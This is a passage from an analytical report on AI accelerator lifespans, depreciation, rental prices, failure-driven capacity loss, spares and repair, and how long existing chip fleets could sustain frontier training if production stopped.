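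Goedecke suspects that the interview was for Tegus, because Tech Fund had credited similar screenshots to that company. Tegus pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions, and he argues that experts who sound confident get more of this work. He also argues that an architect who knew how quickly GPUs failed at Google would probably have given the figures.

The claim rests on one person's guess, and it became stronger as others repeated it. In the original quotation, "a year or two" seems to describe the period of heavy use. Tom's Hardware presented it as the typical lifespan, although it said it could not verify the speaker's name. In August 2026, BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* used the same quotation to suggest that one large data centre may go through 300,000 GPUs in the time a gamer goes through one.

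### What operators say about their old chips

Named executives have described much longer lives. Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), spoke about the A100 at Cisco's AI Summit on 3 February 2026, but accounts of his remark differ. According to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026), an automated news report, he said AWS had never retired an A100 server and was sold out of them. According to Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman said space data centers likely to take longer*, he said AWS had never sold out of A100s and had retired them only when they broke down or reached the end of their life. The second version is a much weaker claim, since AWS decides when a server has reached the end of its life.

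Even the stronger version covers only about five years, because AWS began renting out A100s in 2020. It also gives no failure rate. Goedecke says AWS may have been replacing broken A100s with unused ones it had in stock.

Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's AI infrastructure, said in late 2025 that Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. Those would be the TPU v2 and v3. With 16-bit numbers, Google's newer Ironwood chip does about 15 times as much work per watt as the v2 and eight times as much as the v3. If Google still used the old chips when it could make such efficient new ones, it would have even more reason to keep them once no new ones could be made. But Google may already have retired most of them.

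Both companies have an interest in people believing that chips last a long time. AWS rents out A100s and Google rents out TPUs, and both report higher profits if they can spread hardware costs over more years. Goedecke still takes their statements seriously, because executives rarely lie outright about concrete technical facts. He isn't neutral either, since he is arguing against people who think that current AI use is unsustainable.

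He argues that if investors stopped paying for new chips, AI companies could keep offering their services by running their existing GPUs for six years or more, as long as each one earned more than it cost to run. Operators would also keep old chips if no new ones could be made, and they would have a stronger reason to do so, since customers could still have plenty of money to spend on computing.

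When cloud companies withdrew old GPUs is better evidence than what their executives have said. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that two large clouds dropped Nvidia's K80 after about seven years. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight, and Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, after nine. He says none of these GPUs were withdrawn because they had stopped working. He also reports that only 0.4% of the V100s in Oak Ridge's Summit had a double-bit memory error in five and a half years, compared with 16% of the old batch on Titan.

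These ages run from a model's launch to its final withdrawal. Many individual chips were younger when they were retired, because the cloud providers bought them later or removed them earlier. But the providers could buy far better chips when they made these decisions, and would probably have kept the old ones longer if they couldn't.

### The dispute over depreciation

When a company buys a server, it spreads the expense over the years it expects to use it, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. A $40,000 accelerator results in a yearly charge of $10,000 over four years, or about $6,700 over six, so assuming a longer life raises reported profits in the early years.

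Amazon extended the assumed life of its servers from three years to four in 2020. Google and Microsoft followed, and by 2023 all three companies assumed six years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). In early 2025, Amazon went back to five years for some equipment because AI technology was developing faster. Meta lengthened its schedule in the same reporting season (Cooper, *Hyperscaler depreciation*, 2026).

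| Company | Assumed life (years) |
|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft | 6 |
| Amazon | 6, or 5 for some equipment |
| Meta | 5.5 for most servers |
| CoreWeave | 6 |
| Lambda | 5 |
| Nebius | 4 |

CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius are "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware. All three rely on Nvidia GPUs, so physical differences between the chips cannot explain why one company assumes a useful life of four years and another assumes six.

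In late 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, called the longer depreciation schedules "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that the large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Burry bets against companies he considers overvalued, so he can profit if his argument lowers their share prices.

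His critics give several reasons why old chips keep their value. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) summarises three from the research firm Alpine Macro. The firm argues that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. It also expects growing demand for inference (running finished models to answer users' questions), which often does not need the newest chips. Finally, according to the firm, export controls have made AI chips scarce in China, so buyers there want whatever they can get.

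SiliconANGLE describes a "value cascade", in which a GPU trains large models for two years, answers users' questions for two more, and then does less urgent work. It nevertheless expects the large clouds to settle on five years instead of six. It discloses that many of the companies it covers are its sponsors.

Cooper doubts that the schedules are fraudulent. Under accounting rules, an asset's useful life is the time its owner expects to use it, so companies with different plans can properly assume different lives for the same chip. A company that assumes too long a life also has to report the loss later. Amazon, for example, took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it decided to retire early.

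If Cooper is right about what the schedules mean, neither side's numbers measure how long chips last. Meta's 2025 change reduced that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion without making any chip more durable. A fully depreciated chip can still do as much work as it did when new. A forecaster who used a six-year schedule as a survival curve would predict that a sixth of the original fleet is lost each year and that none remains after the sixth year.

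Schedules do not track a chip's earnings either. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023 earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $14,700 in its third. He assumes the same hours of use in both years, so the whole decline comes from lower rental prices.

### Old chips in the shortage of 2026

Nvidia responds to doubts about chip lifespans by saying that owners can sell old chips or move them to easier work. Princeton CITP argues that used chips have too few buyers to justify a depreciation schedule of five or six years. Nvidia sells more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year, far more than buyers of used chips can spend. Buyers also need power, cooling and technical staff, so the companies able to use old chips are largely the ones trying to sell them.

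Princeton CITP treats renting a GPU as roughly equivalent to buying a used one, so it uses rents as evidence. In December 2025, H100s rented for $2.10 an hour, down from more than $8 at their peak, and A100s rented for $1.35. Princeton CITP concluded that rents had fallen to running costs plus a small margin. It predicted that H100s would be uneconomical in power-limited data centres at any rent once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips became plentiful.

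In 2026, H100 rents rose instead. The table combines figures from Zeoli and two news reports, 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot | Zeoli |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot | Zeoli |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | Zeoli |
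| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | Zeoli |
| August 2026 | $2.69 | Hourly cloud rent | 정 |
| September 2026 | $3.28 | Hourly cloud rent | 정 |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Neocloud transactions | EconoTimes |

Only prices of the same type are comparable. In mid-October, for instance, the median advertised rent was $3.53, while neocloud customers were paying $2.74. Within each type, though, prices rose. One-year contract prices rose 38% in five months, and hourly cloud rents rose 22% in one month.

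정 attributes the increase to a shortage of newer chips, which led companies that could not get enough of them to rent H100s. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that H100 rental prices rose 35% between January and late October. Over the same period, prices rose 160% for the H200, a version with more memory, and also rose for the six-year-old A100.

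These rents left A100 owners with little reason to switch their chips off. Zeoli gives rents of $1.02 to $1.58 an hour in September 2026 and a running cost of about $0.40 an hour, including $0.05 for electricity. If the chip is busy 70% of the time, its owner earns $3,800 to $7,200 a year after running costs. Even if electricity cost ten times as much, the lowest of these rents would still cover the running cost.

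Some operators planned to keep old chips for years. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029. Nvidia made the A100 from 2020 to 2024, so those chips will be five to nine years old when the contract ends. In October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would probably keep using its GPUs for a while after they had fully depreciated. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, reports that he expected this because computing power was still scarce and even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier. Zuckerberg was explaining why Meta prefers owning data centres to renting them, so high values for old chips supported his case.

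The 2026 shortage is the closest thing so far to a test of how a cut-off would affect retirement. Old chips became more valuable, as expected from the worked example, but the shortage was mild compared with a cut-off because factories were still delivering new chips in large numbers. Rents also show only what a chip could earn, and operators have not published how many chips they retired.

#### When the shortage eased

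In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus of computing power. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* reported that multi-year rental rates for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks. At one trading event for GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

But rental price indexes stayed fairly stable, according to 世界新聞網's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, though the indexes get most of their data from neoclouds rather than the larger cloud companies that dominate demand.

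Owners responded by cutting prices and looking for new customers. After Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, SpaceX, which owns them, offered them to others for around $5 an hour, Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. That was less than the market price of $6.53 but many times what Zeoli thinks it costs to run an A100. Rents would have to fall 60% to 75% below their September level before A100 owners would do better by switching their chips off.

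Rents could fall that far if AI companies have been paying more for computing than they can earn from it. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026) relays an analysis by the news site Axios, which found that H100 rents rose in 2026 while the prices AI companies charged for their models' output fell. Axios concludes that providing AI services is becoming more unprofitable. If investors stopped covering the losses, rents would probably drop. A cut-off would tend to raise rents, since AI companies would have fewer chips to compete with and could charge more for their services.

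### Obsolescence that would remain

Some old chips might still become hard to use after a cut-off. Nvidia, for example, stops supporting old GPUs in new versions of CUDA, the software that most AI programs need to run on its chips. In August 2025, CUDA 13.0 dropped support for Volta, the V100's generation, eight years after its launch. Owners can keep running earlier versions, but they may miss security fixes and be unable to use newer AI software.

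Nvidia would have less reason to stop supporting old GPUs if it could not sell new ones, because their owners would be its only remaining customers. Google's TPUs should be easier to support because every training TPU since the v2 has had the same basic design, according to Jouppi and colleagues at Google. TPU programs also go through the same compiler, XLA, which translates them into instructions for each generation. Alpine Macro's estimate for the A100 suggests that continued software work could even increase what old chips can do.

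Old chips are slower at some tasks because they lack newer number formats. Companies increasingly run models with 8-bit numbers, which take half as much memory as 16-bit ones and can be processed twice as fast on chips designed for them. An A100 or TPU v4 doesn't support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, but it can convert the numbers to 16 bits and run the model more slowly. Estimates of total capacity therefore depend on the format, since a TPU v4 has 12% of the capacity of an Ironwood if both use 16-bit numbers, but only 6% if the Ironwood uses 8-bit ones.

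Small memories are a bigger obstacle. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, or 754 gibibytes (GiB), the slightly larger unit that Jouppi and colleagues use.

| Chip | Year | Memory (GiB) | Chips needed to hold the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 16 | 48 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 32 | 24 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 96 | 8 |
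| Ironwood | 2025 | 192 | 4 |

A model can be spread over 48 chips, but the chips then spend more of their time exchanging data. Training needs much more memory because the system also has to store information for updating each parameter. A common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or roughly 6,000 GiB for this model. A full TPU v2 supercomputer has 256 chips and 4,096 GiB of memory, so it could not train the model this way without moving some data to slower memory.

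Much of this obsolescence comes from developers designing models for the newest chips. After a cut-off, no newer chips would arrive, and developers who wanted to use the whole fleet would have to design models that also fit the older ones. The chips with the least memory would still contribute little. By Google's figures, it would take about 1,800 TPU v2 supercomputers to match the peak 16-bit performance of one Ironwood supercomputer.

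## Spares, repair and the capacity lost per failed chip

After a cut-off, operators would want to use nearly every working chip, but some would sit idle because a neighbouring chip had failed. The number of idle chips would depend on how developers divide up a training job, how many spare machines the operator had, and what technicians could repair.

### How one dead chip idles others

*Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually divide training among GPUs. They train several copies of a model, called replicas, on different examples. One replica is generally too big for a single GPU's memory, so they assign successive layers to different groups of GPUs, and each GPU holds a slice of every layer assigned to its group. This slicing, called tensor parallelism, requires the GPUs to exchange results at every layer, so developers normally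 use it only among GPUs with very fast links between them. After each step, all the replicas must combine their results before any of them can continue.

If one GPU fails, the others in its group are missing part of every layer and have to stop. Their replica also stops until the operator finds a healthy GPU or rearranges the job.

Nvidia's fast links typically join eight GPUs in a node or 72 in a rack. Eight-GPU nodes are still a current design. The cluster in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), for example, has eight Nvidia B300 GPUs per node, and larger groups have to communicate over the network between nodes.

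A group of n GPUs is complete only if all n work. If a share p of GPUs is dead, scattered at random, the share of complete groups is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1% of GPUs are dead, about 0.999⁶⁴, or 94%, of 64-GPU groups have no dead GPU. Arfeen and colleagues also report 94% for a cluster of 32,000 GPUs. They say that 0.1% dead can idle about 3,000 GPUs, or nearly 10%. But 32 dead GPUs can idle at most 32 × 64 = 2,048 in their own groups, so the 3,000 presumably includes GPUs elsewhere in the affected replicas.

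Google's TPUs have a similar problem. When a TPU fails during a job that spans several racks, Google's system moves the work on the affected rack to a replacement rack, which optical switches connect directly to the others in the job. *Morphlux* (2025), a paper on connections between chips, notes that the operator may not have enough unused machines to do this for every job.

### Nodes and racks with dead chips

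If one GPU fails in each of eight nodes that hold eight GPUs each, a job that needs complete nodes can't use any of the 56 working GPUs, so eight failures make 64 GPUs unavailable to it. But if technicians take one node apart and use its seven working GPUs to replace the failed ones in the other seven nodes, they get seven complete nodes and lose only eight GPUs, one per failure.

The same method works for racks, where one failure can idle many more GPUs. If 72 racks of 72 GPUs each have one dead GPU, those 72 failures idle all 5,184 GPUs. The 71 working GPUs from one rack could replace the dead ones in the other 71 racks.

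Technicians may not be able to move the GPUs in a rack one at a time. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack has 18 trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). If technicians can only swap whole trays, each GPU failure could also remove up to three working GPUs from service.

| GPUs dead | Eight-GPU nodes still complete | 72-GPU racks still complete | Capacity after swapping four-GPU trays | Capacity after swapping single GPUs |
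|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 49% | 96% | 99% |
| 2% | 85% | 23% | 92% | 98% |
| 5% | 66% | 2.5% | 81% | 95% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.05% | 66% | 90% |

Without swaps, the loss rate for complete groups is the chips' death rate multiplied by the number of chips in a group. If 2% of GPUs died each year, half of them would be gone in 35 years, half the complete eight-GPU nodes in 4.3 years, and half the complete racks in less than six months.

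A sensible operator would prevent that by using working GPUs from damaged nodes to repair others. This should be feasible, since staff on Delta and on Meta's research clusters already replaced individual GPUs. The formula also assumes that permanent failures are spread randomly across nodes. If many of them occur in a few bad nodes, as faults did in the lemon nodes at Meta, fewer nodes will be incomplete. An incomplete node or rack can also still run smaller jobs.

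### Training on incomplete groups

Software can recover some of the stranded capacity without anyone moving hardware. Arfeen and colleagues propose dividing each layer among the surviving GPUs in a group, so each holds a slightly larger slice. The smaller group's replica gets fewer examples per step so that the group doesn't slow down the others.

In the simulation, a complete group of 32 GPUs handles eight examples per step. With two failed GPUs it handles seven, and with four it handles six. Losing 6% of the GPUs therefore reduces the group's work by 12.5%, which is worse than proportional but much better than losing all 32.

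The GPUs that still work can also run at higher power, using the electricity that the failed ones no longer draw. In the simulation, groups with 30 working GPUs kept up with complete groups when each GPU got 15% more power, and groups with 28 did so with 30% more. After a cut-off, though, an operator might be reluctant to run its remaining chips hotter.

Arfeen and colleagues simulated a job on 32,000 GPUs with up to 0.4% of them dead. Dropping every replica with a dead GPU cut throughput by up to 12%. Re-slicing the layers across the replica's working GPUs reduced the loss to 3%, and adding power brought it below 1%. They tested the re-slicing on only two eight-GPU servers. A fleet losing 2% of its chips a year without replacements would have more than 0.4% dead after about ten weeks, so the operator would eventually have to swap hardware as well.

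Companies currently prefer to keep spare machines. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, argues that developers tune the layout of a large job so closely that moving a failed machine's work onto the remaining machines can slow the job down or exhaust their memory. Alibaba keeps 6% of the GPUs in each section of its network as backups. ByteDance bases the size of its reserve on the 99th percentile of past failure rates.

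Operators' preference for a perfect layout makes sense while broken machines keep returning to service. If they stopped returning, operators would have more reason to accept an imperfect one. *ReCycle* (2024), a system for training without spares, sets the reasonable target that a job should lose no more than x% of its speed if x% of the servers fail.

### Time lost to interruptions

An ageing fleet would also lose computing time if its jobs stopped more often. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates this loss from the time spent saving checkpoints and the work that has to be repeated after a failure:

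L(t) = c/t + gλt/2

Here t is the time between checkpoints, c is the time it takes to save one, g is the number of GPUs and λ is the failure rate per GPU. Saving more often increases c/t. Saving less often means repeating more work after a failure, on average half an interval, or t/2. The total is lowest when

t = √(2c / (gλ))

For the Llama 3 run, Epoch AI assumes one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. A checkpoint holds three four-byte numbers for each of the 405 billion parameters, or 4,860 gigabytes, and storage that accepts two terabytes a second can save it in 2.43 seconds. With 16,384 GPUs, a failure occurs every 3.05 hours, or about 11,000 seconds, so

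t = √(2 × 2.43 × 11,000) = 231 seconds

L = 2.43/231 + 231/(2 × 11,000) = 0.021

The run would do best to save a checkpoint about every four minutes, and it would lose 2.1% of its time.

At the best interval, the loss is √(2cgλ), so quadrupling the failure rate would only double the loss, to 4.2%. If half the GPUs had died and the rest failed twice as often, the job would stop as often as before.

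The formula leaves out restart time. Lao and colleagues report that jobs on 8,192 GPUs took an average of 6.47 minutes to restart, of which loading the checkpoint took only 1.56 minutes. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), restoring the checkpoint took only 11.8% of the time between a failure and the next completed training step. If the Llama 3 run had needed 6.47 minutes to restart after each failure, it would have lost another 3.5% of its time, more than the 2.1% in Epoch AI's estimate.

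Better software can shorten these stops. TrainMover prepares a standby machine in advance and reduced the pause to about 20 seconds in tests on 1,024 GPUs. Lao and colleagues estimate that cutting the initialisation time from 4.45 minutes to 20 seconds on a 32,000-GPU job would help as much as adding 2,400 GPUs, about 7% of the total. An operator with no new chips could make that gain only once, but it would offset a few years of low attrition.

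Epoch AI concludes that failures won't limit the size of training runs. With 2.5-second checkpoints, a run would need about 70 million GPUs before failures came as fast as the system could save its progress. But this result concerns whether a huge job can keep running while operators replace its broken machines, so it is little help in estimating how long the same chips would last without replacements.

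### Spares when nothing comes back

Epoch AI also estimates how many spare nodes a cluster of a million GPUs would need. The cluster has 125,000 nodes, of which 20 fail every hour, and replacing one takes a day. The number of nodes out of service is therefore

20 × 24 = 480

That is about 0.4% of the cluster (Epoch AI gives 0.3%). Even if replacement took several days, the cost would stay below 1%.

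The buffer can be this small because it only has to cover one day's failures. If all 20 failures an hour were permanent and no replacements arrived, the 480 spares would run out after a day, and half the nodes would be gone in about six months.

Most failures are not permanent, so the table uses death rates lower than the overall failure rate. At 1% a year, 10,000 of a million GPUs would die each year, or about 27 a day. If each death disabled a whole node, 480 spare nodes would last 18 days. If technicians reused the seven working GPUs in each damaged node, the cluster would use up only 1,250 nodes a year, and the spares would last about 140 days. The last two columns show how many spares, relative to the size of the job, an operator would need at the start to keep the job at full size for five years, assuming spares die as often as chips in use.

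| GPUs dying per year | 480 spare nodes last, without swaps | 480 spare nodes last, with swaps | Five-year spares, without swaps | Five-year spares, with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 days | 140 days | 49% | 5% |
| 3% | 6 days | 47 days | 232% | 16% |
| 9% | 2 days | 16 days | About 3,600% | 57% |

The 9% row corresponds to the unlikely assumption that every GPU and HBM interruption in the Llama 3 log permanently disabled a chip. If 2% of chips failed each year, with swaps, a reserve of 6% like Alibaba's would last about three years.

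Setting spares aside keeps one large job at full size as chips fail, but it doesn't increase the fleet's total capacity. A spare might last longer if left switched off, but it would do no work in the meantime. An operator that could easily change the size of its jobs might do better to run every chip and let the jobs shrink.

### Meta's analysis of sparing strategies

*Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026), a study from Meta, examines where to put spares in a cluster with 72-GPU racks. It uses Markov chains, which describe a system as a set of states and the rates of moving between them. Here the states depend on how many parts are broken, and failures and repairs move the cluster from one state to another. The paper calculates how often a block of GPUs fails, how often the cluster runs out of spare blocks, and how much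 time checkpoints and restarts waste.

The cluster has four zones of 256 racks, and each rack has 36 trays of two GPUs, for a total of 73,728 GPUs. Quirk and colleagues assume a mean time between failures of 20,000 hours for a tray and 10,000 hours for faults that affect the whole rack. The tray figure equals about 22 failures per 100 GPUs per year, somewhat above the 17 interruptions in the Llama 3 log. Repairs take 24 hours on average. The job saves a checkpoint every 250 seconds. Detecting a fault takes a minute, and restarting the job takes six minutes.

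They compare blocks of 72, 36 and 18 GPUs, with and without spare trays inside each block. Their final measure, goodput, is the number of GPUs multiplied by the share of GPU time spent on useful work, adjusted for two effects on speed. Larger blocks train faster because more GPUs can use the fast links, and idle spares free up power, which lets the working GPUs run about 3% faster.

| Working GPUs per block | Idle spares per block | Spare blocks | GPU time spent on useful work | Goodput (GPUs) |
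|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0 | 8.6% | 68.8% | 59,821 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.4% | 68.5% | 61,134 |
| 36 | 0 | 4.7% | 68.0% | 56,110 |
| 32 | 4 | 1.0% | 67.8% | 57,330 |
| 18 | 0 | 2.6% | 66.4% | 49,912 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.9% | 66.0% | 50,307 |

The best design keeps eight of the 72 GPUs in each rack as spares, but it is just 2% better than the design with only spare racks. Both designs lose about 31% of GPU time, mostly to interruptions. With these failure rates, something fails about every half hour, and each failure wastes about nine minutes, including the repeated work.

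Quirk and colleagues checked the formulas against a simulation, and the results differed by less than 1%. Both used the same assumptions, so the agreement confirms the mathematics but not the failure rates.

If block size had no effect on training speed, 36-GPU blocks would be best under most conditions because they need fewer spares. When Quirk and colleagues include the speed advantage of large blocks, 72-GPU blocks are always best, and spares inside the rack become worthwhile when trays fail often or repairs are slow.

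After a cut-off, some repairs would never happen, so spares inside the rack should become more attractive. Suppose that 2% of GPUs die each year and each death disables a two-GPU tray, so 4% of trays are lost each year. A rack that needs all 36 of its trays would fall short after about eight months on average. If four of the 36 were spares, the rack could keep 64 GPUs working for an average of 3.7 years without anyone moving parts between racks.

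Companies study spares mainly to avoid buying too many. *AIReSim* (2026), another simulator of cluster failures, is meant to help operators avoid excess capacity. If new chips might become unavailable, some of that excess would be worth having because it could replace chips that fail.

### What technicians can repair

Technicians can replace a fan, pump, cable, connector or power supply if they have the part. A workshop with suitable soldering equipment can replace a voltage regulator or a small component on an accelerator's board, and may be able to move a working package (the unit that contains the processor and HBM) from a bad board to a good one. It can't make a new processor or HBM stack. Salvaging a good HBM stack from a scrapped accelerator would not help much, because attaching it would probably require a chip-packaging plant's equipment.

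Finding the fault can be as hard as fixing it. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that the copper backplane in GB200 racks was still unreliable after extensive testing, and that operators complained about poor tools for diagnosing it. A backplane fault can idle working GPUs. SemiAnalysis has since reported that Nvidia worked hard to fix the backplane and that its next design, Rubin, has simpler trays without internal cables. Existing racks would still need people who understood the old design.

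How much repair could reduce attrition depends on what has failed and which parts are still for sale. Suppose 100 accelerators die, 70 from a failed board and 30 from a failed package, and the other component still works in each. If factories still make boards, technicians could in principle restore the 70 with failed boards. If not, they could restore 30 by reusing the working boards, or more if small parts from one scrapped board could fix several others. In a fleet that would otherwise lose 3% of its chips a year, the loss would fall to 0.9% with new boards, or to 2.1% if technicians could only reuse whole boards.

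The 70–30 split is only an example. The failure logs from Meta and Delta don't separate dead packages from faulty boards, so they don't show the actual split. Titan was an extreme case because almost all the failures that forced its mass replacement came from the card.

### The repair trade in China

About a dozen small companies in China were repairing Nvidia's A100 and H100 accelerators in 2025, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace those chips there because the United States banned their sale to China in September 2022.

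One company in Shenzhen had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it started on AI chips in late 2024. It now repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and has a room that can hold 256 servers for testing the chips. A second company can repair up to 200 a month. Together, the two could repair up to 8,400 a year. Nobody knows how many restricted GPUs are in China, so these numbers don't give a failure rate.

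The larger company charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, and the smaller one charges about 10% of the original price. Their services include replacing broken parts, repairing fans and boards, and diagnosing and repairing memory faults. The report doesn't describe what a memory repair involves, and a small workshop probably couldn't replace an HBM stack.

Neither company gave a success rate, and demand could be strong even if most repairs failed. If only one repair in ten succeeded and customers paid for every attempt, a working H100 would cost them 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. In China, a server with eight B200s, a newer Nvidia GPU, cost more than 3 million yuan, or at least 375,000 yuan per GPU. Owners therefore have good reason to try repairs with poor odds, and they would have even more reason if nobody could buy a new GPU.

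Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. If that were the average for all GPUs, and failures came at a steady rate, 20 to 50 of every 100 would need repair each year, far above Delta's replacement rate of less than 1%. But repairers see only broken GPUs, so their figure, like the 2.8-year average for Titan, may leave out the ones that keep working. Some GPUs in China have also run around the clock for years.

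Repairers profit from demand for their work, while Nvidia has an interest in discouraging it. An Nvidia spokesperson called using restricted products without official support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but the existence of a repair trade suggests that repair is at least sometimes worthwhile.

Repair in China is only a partial test of a cut-off, because smugglers kept bringing in new GPUs and repairers could buy ordinary electronic parts from nearby factories. A treaty that stopped only AI chips would leave repairers elsewhere with similar access to parts, but without the smuggled GPUs.

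### When other parts run out too

A war over Taiwan could also stop production of many of the boards, power parts and servers made there. Dismantled nodes would provide some spares. If an operator took apart one node in eight for its GPUs, that node's power supplies, network cards and CPUs could be used to repair the other seven. These spares would be enough only if those parts failed no faster than the GPUs.

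Suppose a fleet loses 2% of its GPUs a year and 5% of its power supplies, and every node needs a full set of both. After five years, 90% of the GPUs would still work, but there would be power supplies for only 78% of the nodes. If factories still made power supplies, the fleet could use all of its working GPUs.

Even a ban on accelerators alone could affect parts that do no training themselves. A GB300 rack needs 18 special switch chips to connect its GPUs and has 36 ordinary processors built into the GPU modules. Whether operators could replace these parts would depend on how the treaty defined an accelerator. Negotiators could ban the parts if they wanted existing clusters to stop working sooner, or exempt spares if they wanted to preserve the clusters.

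Power equipment can be hard to get even in normal times. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Supply Chain Survey Results* (2026), 62% of respondents reported supply delays in the previous 18 months. The delays most affected power distribution units and uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), the battery systems that keep servers running when the grid fails. Delays are much milder than a complete stop in supply, but they suggest which parts operators might want to stockpile.

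Russia provides some evidence of what happens when sanctions make this equipment harder to replace. In April 2026, the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine claimed in *Data Centers in russia Are Failing En Masse* that batteries, diesel generators and cooling systems were failing after 10 to 15 years of use, and that this had affected about 20% of commercial data centres. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in making Russian infrastructure look weak. The agency attributes the 20% figure to unnamed market participants and doesn't mention GPUs.

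A Russian source suggests that the underlying problem is real, though not necessarily that severe. *Renovation method as a means of maintaining the required level of operational readiness* (Maslov and Semenov, 2026) proposes renovating old uninterruptible power supplies to keep data centres running, partly because of the state of the market. But Russia still seems to be getting accelerators, so its experience does not show how they would fare without any new supply. The Russian cloud company Selectel lists H100s and H200s among the GPUs it added to its range in 2025 and 2026.

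## Projections of how long existing clusters could sustain frontier progress

The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Under most plausible failure rates, much of that capacity would still work five years after production stopped. But training runs could keep growing for at most about three years, because each one would have to take a larger share of the same chips.

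### The installed base

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. One Google Ironwood TPU, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so most of the figures are estimates that could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

The table covers some of the main chips. According to Epoch AI's methodology, Nvidia disclosed the Hopper and Blackwell counts and Amazon disclosed the Trainium2 count. The other counts are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. The Blackwell conversion assumes each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

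| Chip | Sales period | Units (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 2022 to 2023 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100 and H200), outside China | To October 2025 | 4 | 4 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, outside China | To October 2025 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | To early 2026 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Google TPU v5e | Late 2022 to 2024 | 2.3 | 0.45 |
| Google TPU v5p and v6e | Late 2023 to 2024 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
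| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 2024 | 0.45 | 0.2 |

These rows add up to about 14 million H100-equivalents. The other 6 million or so include the TPUs Google bought in 2025, Nvidia's sales in the last two months of that year, AMD's chips, and the chips Nvidia made for China.

Epoch AI's own model gives 2.5 million Blackwell chips instead of 3 million, and Epoch AI has not fully explained the difference. On either count, Blackwell overtook Hopper in total computing power about a year after Nvidia began shipping it. Many of the failure records come from A100s, but the A100s and A800s that Nvidia sold in 2022 and 2023 supply less than 2% of the total computing power.

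#### Growth since 2025

Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than the 2.3-fold in its older estimate, which covered only Nvidia chips and ended in 2024. Growth has slowed a little. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the page reported in October 2026 that they had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

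These growth rates give a rough total for the end of 2026. The stock tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so chipmakers must have sold about 13 million that year. If they sell 2.5 times as many in 2026, they will add 33 million and bring the total to 53 million. Multiplying 20 million by 2.6 gives a similar total, 52 million. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of what all chipmakers combined had sold by the end of 2025.

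#### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned about a quarter of the world total. The United States has received 72% of the computing power sold since 2022, and China has received about 10%, including the chips it makes itself.

#### The lifetime assumed in the count

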